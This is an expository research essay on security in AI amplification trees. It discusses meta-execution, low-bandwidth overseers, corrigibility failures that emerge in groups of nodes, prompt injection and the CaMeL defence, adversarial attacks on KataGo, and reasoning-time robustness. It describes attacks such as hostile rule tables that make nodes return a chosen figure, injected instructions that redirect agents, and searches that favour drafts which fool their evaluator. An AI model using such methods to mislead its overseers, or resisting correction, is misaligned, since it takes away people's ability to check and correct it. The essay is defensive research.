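In Christiano's 2018 contest, eric_langlois won a prize for an objection about the system as a whole. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. Nodes can keep a program's memory behind one pointer and its current position behind another, then update both step by step. Each node might only answer a harmless question like "What does rule {r} say to do after symbol {s}?"

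A particular tree need not use this ability. But Langlois pointed out that systems often become Turing complete by accident, and expected the same of any meta-execution system that is useful for general questions. An attacker might then be able to make the tree run a program of their choice. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack on ordinary software in which the attacker controls the order in which the computer runs fragments of existing code, without adding any code.

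In the reactor tree, the seller of design B could put a long table of rules into the containment chapter under the heading "Method for calculating the failure rate". Nodes that followed the rules one at a time would return whatever figure the seller wanted, without any of them reading anything persuasive. The tree's own search could cause the same problem if each draft included its own calculation method, because the scoring would favour methods that give low failure rates.

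A system that can run any program does not necessarily let its input determine which one runs. An ordinary computer, for example, can add up a column of figures without treating them as instructions. The danger depends on how well nodes keep data and instructions apart, which is difficult because both arrive in ordinary language and a node should sometimes follow a method described in a document.

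William Saunders added that designers may have to accept Turing completeness and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or rarely succeed. In that case, showing each node less could make the tree less secure, because the nodes are also less able to detect a malicious input. For example, a node that sees only one rule cannot notice that the seller's method ignores the cooling system, but an engineer who read the whole containment chapter might.

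The same lack of context makes mistakes hard to trace. Wei Dai observed that a programmer with a wrong result can look at what each part of the program returned and check whether it seems sensible. Nodes that see only fragments often cannot tell. Saunders suggested starting from the correct final answer and working backward, asking at each node how its subanswers would need to change. But this requires knowing the correct answer, and people build these trees for questions that nobody can answer alone.

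### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work". He gave no reason there, but in the post with the complexity argument he described two problems that meta-execution leaves unsolved.

One drawback is that the tree loses skills that people cannot break into smaller tasks, such as translation. Christiano proposed to go on dividing tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the tree might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer". It would have to recover its lost abilities from outside sources, weighing the benefit of each source against the risk of reading it. He considered it a key open question whether many copies of such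 an overseer could still become arbitrarily capable.

Wei Dai argued that the loss would also affect how well the tree understands requests. As a test, he had suggested an ambiguous sentence about how "some of the undisciplined children in his class" could not sit still for long. Christiano's method of cutting sentences in two easily found one reading, but he was not sure it could find the other without a very large search through a database of sentences or of nearby meanings. A tree that reads this way might interpret requests too literally without detecting the mistake. Christiano considered such misunderstandings failures of competence, and less dangerous than a system that resists correction.

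The other problem is that a group can resist correction even if all its members are corrigible, meaning that they cooperate with the user and help correct mistakes. One possible cause is selection among the messages that spread in the group. Christiano thought further rounds of amplification could probably control this selection. A series of innocent questions can also cause the problem. Suppose a node asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description {V}. It then asks "What behaviour is best according to {V}?" If {V} is slightly wrong, the best behaviour according to {V} may include stopping the user from correcting it.

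Saunders and Wei Dai both found this example confusing, and Christiano explained it further in the comments. He recommended asking "My best guess about the user's values is {V}. What should I do?" This wording makes clear that {V} is a guess about a real person, whom the system can ask. The original question leaves out that context, so a node could answer it carefully and still contribute to a harmful plan.

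Christiano concluded that, besides being sensible, the people at the nodes have to understand which kinds of optimization make a system resist correction, and avoid introducing them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this already, but he expected it to go well only because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

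## Restricting each part to a finite set of inputs

Meta-execution lets a node leave a pointer unopened, but the node can still open one and read whatever is there. Christiano's stricter proposal lets a node read only inputs from a finite set fixed in advance. This limit covers both the question the node receives and the subanswers that come back. The node passes everything else to other nodes unread. In his 2018 explanation of the scheme, Saunders called a node under this restriction a low-bandwidth overseer.

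A high-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read as much of the input as time allows. Saunders thought readers could easily miss that Christiano had moved from this version to the restricted one. He warned them against finding amplification plausible because a tree of ordinary people is easy to imagine, and then counting Christiano's optimism as further evidence, since Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work.

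In the reactor tree, the node for design B would never receive the containment chapter or a sentence quoted from it. It could receive the question "If {x} fails, how likely is {y} to fail too?" only if the designers had put that question on the list.

### How large the set could be

Saunders reported Christiano's guess that a set of about 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. He also worked out roughly how much a node could read at each size:

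| Kind of input | With 10⁸ inputs | With 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels of any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row is generous because it implies that predicting each word is about as hard as guessing among six options. If it is more like guessing among 64, as in the earlier example of a filter for unlikely text, the range is 4 to 17 words. The sentence about the independent board has 15 words, so the set would have about 10¹² inputs on Saunders's estimate and 10²⁷ with 64 options per word. Both sizes are in the range where Christiano wasn't sure whether attacks would appear.

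Christiano was talking about random samples rather than the size of a set. He imagined drawing queries from μ, the distribution of queries that a well-meaning person might make up, and giving them to a thoughtful researcher who had heard about all the known dangers. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ such queries to contain no attack. The two versions are close. At most 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more, so a list of all of them would fit Saunders's limit. But random draws repeat the common queries and miss some of the rare ones. A query with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws.

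### Replacing the person with a table

If the set is finite, the designers could ask H every question in it beforehand and record the answers. A commenter under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a post by Wei Dai, added that the designers could ask each question several times if H's answers vary. The node is then a lookup table. Saunders argued from this that anyone who doubts that a large tree of lookup tables could do a certain task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth humans could do it.

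Earlier defences weaken as the search inside the tree grows, but no search can give a node an input outside the table. If every entry in the table is acceptable, no node misbehaves, however many drafts the tree compares.

A table also makes it easier to control the spread of persuasive messages. In Wentworth's example, people on the way up the tree each decide to forward an urgent warning that none of them can check. In a table, that decision might be a single entry: "The sender of {x} says the root must see it. Forward it?" The designers can decide the answer once, without time pressure, and have every node send {x} for checking first. The reply is the same whatever has happened elsewhere in the tree, so a corrupted message cannot make the node that handles it help spread it.

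The designers can also prepare H before filling in the table. Another comment in the thread pointed out that the limits on reading and thinking time apply only while the tree runs. Beforehand, researchers could train H in AI safety, write an "overseer's manual" on how small questions can lead to misunderstandings, and try to trick H with difficult queries. The approach then depends on whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could teach someone to answer well, rather than on whether H would work out the answer alone in fifteen minutes.

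The table covers only H's part, so checking it reveals nothing about the errors that distillation adds.

### What it costs to check the entries

Reading 10⁸ entries at one minute each would take one person about 190 years without a break, or some 800 years of full-time work. A staff of 800 could finish in a year, but they would have to start again whenever the designers revised H's instructions. The designers would probably rely on samples or automated checks instead. With 10³⁰ entries they would have to, because even a computer that checked a trillion entries a second would need about 32 billion years to check them all.

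Christiano proposed looking for attacks instead of reading everything. He estimated that one person producing a query every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. He suspected that a little deliberate selection would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. If the factor were 50, a year's work by ten people would match 10⁸ random queries. He therefore considered such a test easy and would have been surprised if it found an attack on a careful overseer.

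That estimate depends heavily on the selection factor, which nobody has measured. Random checks alone would be much weaker. If checkers read a million entries at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about three entries in a million are bad, but that still allows about 300 bad entries in the whole table. If some of those entries make a design look safer than it is, a wide search will favour drafts that lead nodes to them, so the people looking for bad entries have to find them before the tree's own search does.

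A program could help check the entries by comparing the answers to differently worded versions of the same question and flagging any that disagree. It would miss a mistake that H makes consistently, just as the consistency tests missed the learner that treated 1 as a prime. A model could also judge every entry, but if it has learned from H, it may approve the entries on which H is wrong.

### What the nodes can no longer do

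The thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* gives an example of useful work on a small input. A node reads "List some facts that relate humans, age, and the ocean" and replies with a pointer to the fact that young humans can't swim in the ocean. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 170 billion ways to choose the three terms. A table with 10⁸ entries could cover every three-word combination from a vocabulary of only about 840 words, and it would have no room for any other kind of question.

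The designers therefore have to decide in advance which questions are worth including, and that means knowing how to divide up the tasks. In a high-bandwidth tree, they could leave some of this until a problem arises. The tree could summarise the relevant facts and hand them to a competent person, who might decide well without having a theory of good decisions. Saunders listed what the designers of a low-bandwidth tree would have to work out first:

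- how to split tasks into tiny pieces that add up to a capable system and keep the user in control;
- a precise enough idea of corrigibility to tell whether a particular way of splitting a task preserves it;
- enough understanding of how people settle philosophical questions to write the process down as steps for lookup tables.

He concluded that "AI learns to reason from humans" no longer described the scheme accurately. People would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from the explicit version. This made him more nervous about whether the scheme would work.

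Wei Dai thought that splitting tasks into small pieces would lose the tacit skill behind corrigibility, as Christiano had accepted it would for translation. A person trying to be helpful draws on a general sense of what people are like, forms a picture of the particular user, and weighs the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. People may be able to use much of this judgement only when they face a whole task in its context, in which case a tree of tiny questions would never draw on it.

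Wei Dai argued that recovering the missing skills from outside sources, as Christiano proposed, brings back the original problem. If the system sends outsiders long messages, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers, while consulting them in tiny pieces loses the same information as before. Christiano hoped for a table that became better at understanding users through amplification without ever introducing harmful optimization. He did not expect it to be good at this from the start.

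Wei Dai also asked why the scheme would still need people. He argued that if they can't use their natural understanding, they are working as "human transistors", and the designers might as well write the algorithm themselves. The reply was that an algorithm can work but be exponentially slow, in which case amplification could train a faster model to approximate it. People answering small questions can also express more than a program written by hand.

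This exchange concerns what Christiano called a core for reasoning, a set of simple questions whose recorded answers, used often enough, can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If humans can reason about anything at all, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be a core. It is hard to find one small enough to check. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from humans.

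One participant in the thread saw a trade-off in how much each node can read. If nodes read a lot, the tree might be competent but start optimizing for bad outcomes. Tight restrictions might prevent that but leave the tree too incompetent to detect when its plans would go wrong. The participant was unsure whether any setting in between would make the tree competent enough while keeping it from optimizing for bad outcomes.

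### Whether such a tree could compete

Classifying a photograph seems hard for nodes that can read at most 24 pixels. Saunders quoted Christiano's description of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate. Christiano had played it three times. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and supports this with simpler claims, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel.

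Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. If each claim halves the area in dispute, about twenty claims narrow it from a million pixels to one. An amplification tree could follow the same claims in reverse, starting with pixels and building up to lines, ears and cats. Christiano saw this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images.

The game is better evidence that small inputs are enough to check a description than to find one. The honest debater has seen the whole picture and knows where the ears are, whereas a tree of low-bandwidth nodes has to propose possible lines and ears and test them, probably in large numbers. That would be a proposal search, so the tree would again depend on how well its evaluator distinguishes an ear from a pattern that merely passes the tests for one.

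When Hubinger doubted that such a tree could compete, Wei Dai asked whether anyone had written up the argument and whether Christiano agreed. As far as Wei Dai knew, Christiano was still evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer.

An argument from the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* supports Hubinger's view. A tree that translates through small questions needs explicit knowledge of linguistics. Machine learning can already produce good translators from pairs of sentences, but learning to apply linguistics well enough to match them may be much harder. The tree would then fall behind a competitor that learned to translate directly. Similarly, a model might learn to predict some property of a molecule from data alone, while a tree might have to learn to simulate quantum mechanics to make the same prediction. The reply was that the tree could use whatever pattern the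 competitor's model had found instead of doing the physics, but that some of those patterns would work for reasons nobody understands, and someone would have to argue separately that they were safe.

Experiments with less restricted people can also provide evidence against the low-bandwidth version. Saunders pointed out that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, while success might show how to divide the pieces further. Ought's judges could read 650 characters, far beyond either of Christiano's numbers, and they still struggled to judge a music review with their trees.

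### Safe inputs in harmful combinations

A node may read several messages before it replies. If it reads four, each drawn from a set of 1,000, it could have read any of 1,000⁴ = 10¹² sequences. Checking the 1,000 messages one at a time would miss an attack that builds up over the conversation, which Christiano's definition includes because it counts an attack as a sequence of messages. The limit therefore has to apply to everything a node has read, so nodes must either start afresh after a very short exchange or keep what they learn behind pointers.

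Combinations are harder to control between nodes. Suppose checkers accept an entry if its numerical answer is within 20% of the truth, and half the entries understate a risk by 20% while the other half overstate it by the same amount. An estimate that multiplies twenty independent entries will usually be fairly accurate, because the errors largely cancel. But for about one design in a million, all twenty entries understate the risk, and the design looks 87 times as safe as it is. A search over a million designs has about a 61% chance of including at least one such design. The error can occur even though every entry passed its check and no node read anything that could corrupt it.

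Even if every part of the tree is a lookup table with a finite set of inputs, instructions can still combine so that the tree runs a program that nobody chose.

The table therefore protects nodes from corruption, but a search can still exploit the tree's ordinary errors. To deal with those errors, the designers would have to check how entries work together, for instance by having engineers recalculate the risk of the winning design from the original data. Nobody could test every combination in advance, because even six steps through a table of 10⁸ entries allow up to 10⁴⁸ sequences.

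### Planners that never read untrusted text

Software agents built on language models face a related problem called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Developers often add warnings to the agent's instructions or train the model to ignore such text, but neither defense gives a formal guarantee, and attackers can adapt to both.

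*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an alternative called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each tool call. If the user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague and a hidden instruction changes the address, the interpreter can trace the new address to an untrusted document and block the message.

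CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents under prompt injection, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its task performance comparable. But some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable on other tasks, because a planner that does not read a document cannot change its plan in response to something unexpected in it. For example, a user might reasonably ask an agent to do whatever the safety inspector's letter asks, but the agent can't do that without letting the letter determine the plan.

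The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and its rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of restricted Python for the plans. Python programs can change a variable's type, jump elsewhere when an error occurs and inspect their own structure, which makes it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. It also explains why tracking the origin of data adds protection to an ordinary sandbox, which controls only what the whole agent may do. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out secrets in a plausible message.

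CaMeL's planner resembles a node that handles text through pointers, and CaMeL is evidence that a system can do practical work without letting its planner read everything. But CaMeL doesn't restrict its models to a finite set of inputs. The planner accepts any request from the user, and the quarantined model reads the hostile text in full. An attacker can still fool the quarantined model, but the design limits what that model can do once fooled.

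That limit is valuable when the danger is an unauthorised action, but in a tree, wrong answers are also a danger. Suppose CaMeL runs the reactor comparison, and the plan is to get a failure rate from each design file and return the design with the lowest rate. The quarantined model reads the sentence about the independent board, skips its checks and returns an implausibly low rate for design B. No rule blocks this output because the plan expects a failure rate, so the agent recommends B.

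CaMeL also assumes a clear boundary between the trusted user and the untrusted world. In a tree, most questions come from other nodes, and a draft that misleads the evaluator may come from a node that was trying to help. Labelling such a draft "internal" would make it look trustworthy. A tree could still borrow the practice of recording where data came from, if the evaluator could also see in the record how many other drafts this one was chosen over.

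## Experiments on whether more search or more reasoning protects a weak part

No one seems to have published an experiment that built a large amplification tree and measured how often its own search made its nodes fail. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues cannot provide this measurement because they replaced H with a hard-coded program. The closest evidence comes from Go programs that search further ahead, language models that reason for longer, and pipelines that split a task among several model calls. In many of these experiments, an outside attacker supplied the bad input. Such experiments can reveal a weakness and how much extra computation reduces it, but not how often a system would encounter the weakness without an attacker.

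### Go programs that search further ahead

Christiano's comparison of amplification with AlphaZero also applies to KataGo, because its neural network learns to imitate a tree search that uses the network's own judgements of positions. Attacks on KataGo therefore test whether a large search can make up for a weak component.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Amateurs can beat this adversary, but it won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

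KataGo's search size is measured in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 97% of games. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%.

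More search helped, but slowly. A likely reason is that nearly every position the search examines contains the same ring, so the network repeats its mistake, as five copies of a node might when given the same bad input. The search corrects the mistake only if it follows a line of play to the capture.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of hardening KataGo's network by training new adversaries against each version. In the first, KataGo's developers had added positions with rings to its training games. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. In the third, they replaced the network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

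| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins with a smaller search | Adversary's wins with a larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |

The version with a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits. For the four versions in the table, each doubling of the search divided the adversary's odds of winning by 1.2 to 1.5. At the rate for the May 2024 network, cutting the adversary's win rate from 56% to 1% would take more than twenty further doublings, or several million times as much search. That is a rough extrapolation from two points. Some attacks were much easier to stop. One adversary's win rate against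 the version with nine rounds of training fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and the earlier ones, but new adversaries could still beat it, often with a different kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was responsible, because a program whose opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning has little need to explore unfamiliar positions. An amplification tree made of copies could have the same problem. There seems to be no later published study of attacks on KataGo, so these results describe networks from 2022 to 2024.

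The attack came from outside, but KataGo's search contributed by choosing moves that led to positions its network overrated. The same thing might happen without an adversary. To test this, researchers could collect the future positions that KataGo's search rates highest in ordinary games, along with positions picked at random from the same searches, and use a differently trained network and a much deeper search to rate both sets again. If KataGo overrates the top-rated positions by more than the random ones, and the gap widens as it searches further, its search is finding its network's mistakes.

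### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Search can also make decisions worse without any adversary. Dana Nau described this effect, called game-tree pathology, in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and the computer chess researcher Don Beal found it independently at about the same time. They studied minimax, the standard way to search a two-player game. A minimax program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and then works backward, assuming that each player will choose the best available move.

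Take a simple game in which every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose the values of neighbouring positions are independent and 61.8% of positions are won, which is the share that stays the same at every level. Let α be the chance that the program calls a won position lost, and β the chance that it calls a lost position won. One level higher, these become

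β′ = 1 − (1 − α)²

α′ = 0.764 · β(1 − α) + 0.236 · β².

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so misjudging either one causes an error. In 76.4% of won positions, exactly one move wins, and the program overlooks the win if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly. In the remaining 23.6%, both moves win, so the program overlooks the win only if it misjudges both.

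If the program misjudges 1% of positions in each category, then after working back through ten levels, it misjudges the starting position about 7.5% of the time. Estimating the starting position directly would have been more accurate. An evaluator in an amplification tree could have a similar structure if it looks for an objection to a proposal, then an answer to the objection, then a flaw in the answer.

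Most real games do not behave like this. *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024) reports that several studies found a strong positive correlation between deeper search and better play, and that deeper minimax search works poorly when the values of a position and its successors are not strongly correlated. These values are usually strongly correlated in real games, since a single move rarely changes a position completely.

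Abramson tested another possible cause in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), first presented in 1985. He ran a game-playing program with two evaluation functions. One recognised wins only at the bottom of the game tree, and the other recognised them at various levels. Deeper search made the program's decisions worse with the first function but not with the second.

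If the result carries over, an amplification tree would benefit from nodes that can settle some questions early with a direct test, such as measuring the flow through a pump. Researchers could check this on questions with known answers. They would keep the component fixed, make the tree deeper and see whether accuracy falls, then repeat this with tests available at intermediate nodes. All the errors would come from inside the tree, but they would be ordinary errors that its structure magnifies, so the experiment would not show whether the tree produces text that corrupts its readers.

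### Language models that reason for longer

Attacks on language models are closer to the case of a node that reads a persuasive message. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage. An attacker filled the passage with text intended to change the answer, for example by adding one to it. The researchers varied both the attacker's effort and how much the model reasoned.

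For a given level of attacker effort, attacks on the maths problems generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. Extra reasoning also helped when attackers hid instructions in web pages. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In a separate test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels differed little from one another.

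Extra reasoning had little effect when the rule was unclear. An attacker seeking harmful information could often rephrase the request so that answering no longer clearly broke the rules, and it succeeded within a few attempts however much the model reasoned. Some attacks also made the model reason less, which made it easier to mislead. However, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

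The authors say that extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but only if the model knows the rule and can tell instructions from data. In the reactor tree, more time to reason might therefore help a node with the rule "recalculate every figure". A node that has to decide whether a safety case is convincing has a much vaguer task, closer to the ones where reasoning helped least.

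Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models. They varied each model's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At the higher limit, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

The results reversed when the researchers looked for unwanted text in the reasoning itself, even if the final answer was fine. By this measure, the success rate of a model called R1-Qwen-14B against planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The explanation is partly arithmetic. If each token has a chance of at least p of being harmful, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one harmful token in L tokens is at least

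1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

If p is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues stress that the practical danger depends on the attacker's goal and on what the reasoning can affect.

Parents in an amplification tree read what their children send, so it matters whether a child sends its full reasoning or only its answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) argues that models that call themselves should discard the reasoning for each subtask once they have the answer, so that mistakes in the reasoning cannot affect other parts of the computation. A parent would then see less of its children's output, but it would also lose evidence that a child's reasoning had gone wrong. Any mistake that carried over into the child's answer would still reach the parent.

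Extra reasoning may also help a tree's weakest components least, although they need it most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because it works best when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, less robust models benefited from extra reasoning once the researchers weakened the attack enough to bring it closer to that data. This fits Christiano's view that security amplification must start with a fairly secure component. It also suggests that reasoning may help distilled models less, since they may have to read messages unlike anything in their training.

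The attacks in these studies came from outside the model. To test attacks that arise inside it, a model could write a thousand honest solutions to each maths problem, and a judge model could pick the best after short or long reasoning. Researchers would compare how often the judge accepts wrong solutions among its picks and among random solutions. This resembles the experiments on reward-model overoptimization, but it also varies the judge's reasoning time. If longer reasoning reduces mistakes on random solutions but not on the judge's picks, the search is concentrating on the mistakes that reasoning cannot fix.

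### Pipelines whose own messages cause errors

For its January 2020 experiment on factored evaluation, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without reading the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when there were no supporting steps, but did better with one or two layers of steps. Ought called the analysis exploratory and noted flaws in its method. Because Ought planted the false arguments, the experiment tested whether a tree could catch a bad argument, but not whether it would produce one. To test the latter, participants could argue honestly for many claims while Ought kept only the arguments that evaluators found most convincing.

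Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured errors that a pipeline causes by itself. They gave maths problems to pipelines of three or four stages, each a call to the same language model. In one version, the first stage received the problem and each later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. They compared the two versions on 21 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems from each of two collections.

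The largest loss was for Google's gemma-3-12B, which solved 15% of the problems in one collection when the later stages could not see the original problem, 55.5% when they could, and 79.5% in a single call without a pipeline. In the four-stage pipeline, the loss was statistically clear for 17 of 20 models on that collection and 16 of 20 on the other. To test whether the extra text helped only because of its length, the researchers tried a version of the problem with nearly every word blanked out, and it recovered none of the loss.

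Much of the loss came from one instruction, which told the first stage of a three-stage pipeline to list the quantities in the problem and the question to answer. When the researchers told it to include "every relationship stated between them" as well, gemma-3-12B lost 7 points instead of 36.5. The change helped all nine models tested on that collection. Newer models are also affected. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in one call but lost 37 points in the four-stage pipeline.

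This gives a rough idea of how much performance might drop when raw text is hidden from nodes, as in meta-execution and bounded query spaces. The simplest repair is to show the original problem to the stage that receives the incomplete message. This recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that gemma-3-12B lost in one pipeline. But in an amplification tree, it would also expose the receiving node to any misleading sentence in the original. Giving the sender better instructions avoids this risk, if the designers know what the receiver will need.

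The harmful messages in these pipelines came from the pipelines' own stages, but they were incomplete rather than persuasive, and no search selected them. Researchers could add a search in which the first stage writes a hundred summaries of each problem and the pipeline keeps the one that makes the next stage most confident. Leaving out a complication makes a problem look easier, so this search might favor incomplete summaries. If the chosen summaries omit more than random ones do, the pipeline is selecting messages that mislead its own components.

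Other systems let a model decide how to split up a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model and tell the model little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes programs that pass pieces of the text to copies of itself, much as a node in meta-execution works with pointers. The researchers tested up to three levels of calls, with GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below it. On twenty questions that required comparing pairs of entries in a text, the score was 43.9 with no calls to copies, 58 with one level, 65.5 with two and 76 with three. On questions about computer code, it rose from 58 to 66 with two levels, then fell back to 58 with three. For another model, Qwen3-Coder, adding one level lowered the score on the code questions from 66 to 56.

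*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the method, found that deeper recursion lowered accuracy and examined the logs for the cause. Some copies made up facts from memory instead of searching the text. Others kept making new calls to check answers they had already found. One run took more than twelve minutes and then failed to give its answer in the required format. These failures came from the system's own calls, but the experiment did not select messages for how well they misled a reader.

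*Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's own subquestions helped and harmed its answers. The model answered 500 questions about images, first asking itself simpler questions. It got 69 questions right that the original model had missed, but missed 42 that the original had answered correctly. The new errors were concentrated in simple questions, such as those about colour, that did not need to be split up. In many of these errors, a subanswer contained the right idea but the scoring did not accept the wording of the final answer, so the count of 42 overstates the harm to the model's reasoning.

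Long chains can work if each step is simple and easy to correct. For an even chance of completing a million independent steps without a mistake, the error rate must be below about one in 1.4 million per step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed such a task by dividing it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each step. The system also discarded outputs with suspect formatting, partly because their errors might be correlated. This is good evidence that a large system can control ordinary errors, but the formatting check would not catch a persuasive message that was formatted normally.

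### How to test a tree directly

A direct test needs a task on which people can measure the evaluator's mistakes independently. The reactor example could be adapted as follows:

1. A model drafts many reactor designs, each with an estimated failure rate and a short safety case. Its instructions ask for accuracy and do not mention persuasion. A separate program calculates the true failure rate.
2. An evaluator tree made of copies of the model scores the drafts without access to that program.
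3. The researchers compare the highest-scoring of n drafts with a draft picked at random, and count how often the evaluator accepts a badly wrong figure in each.
4. Whenever it does, they rewrite the safety case in plain language with the same figures and run the evaluator again several times. If it now consistently catches the error, the original wording was probably a bad input.

If the wording misleads the evaluator more often in the winning drafts than in random ones, the tree has generated adversarial inputs for its own components. The researchers could then increase n and the size of the evaluator separately, which could show how much larger the evaluator must be to keep the failure rate constant as the search grows. This would bear on the disagreement between Christiano and Turner.

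The number of drafts an experiment needs depends on how common the dangerous ones are. Suppose one draft in 10,000 has wording that fools the evaluator and wins whenever it appears. In 200 searches over 1,000 drafts each, about 19 would select such a draft, while 200 random drafts would have only a 2% chance of including one. If the rate is one in a million, the same 200 searches would probably find nothing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about three million drafts, and evaluating them with a 100-node evaluator would take 300 million model calls.

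Researchers could first check the method by training a weakness into the evaluator, such as skipping its calculations whenever a draft mentions an independent board. If a known share of drafts contains this wording, they can predict how often those drafts should win and see whether the experiment detects the weakness. They could then remove the planted weakness and look for natural ones. Finding none would rule out only weaknesses common enough for a search of that size to reach.

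A longer version of the experiment would distil the winning drafts into a new model and repeat the search. One group of models would imitate the winners, another would train on the evaluator's scores, and a control group would imitate random drafts. If misleading wording became more common only in the first two groups, selection would be training the models to exploit the evaluator. The researchers would also need to test every generation of drafts on a saved copy of the original evaluator, because otherwise they could mistake a change in the evaluator for a change in the drafts.
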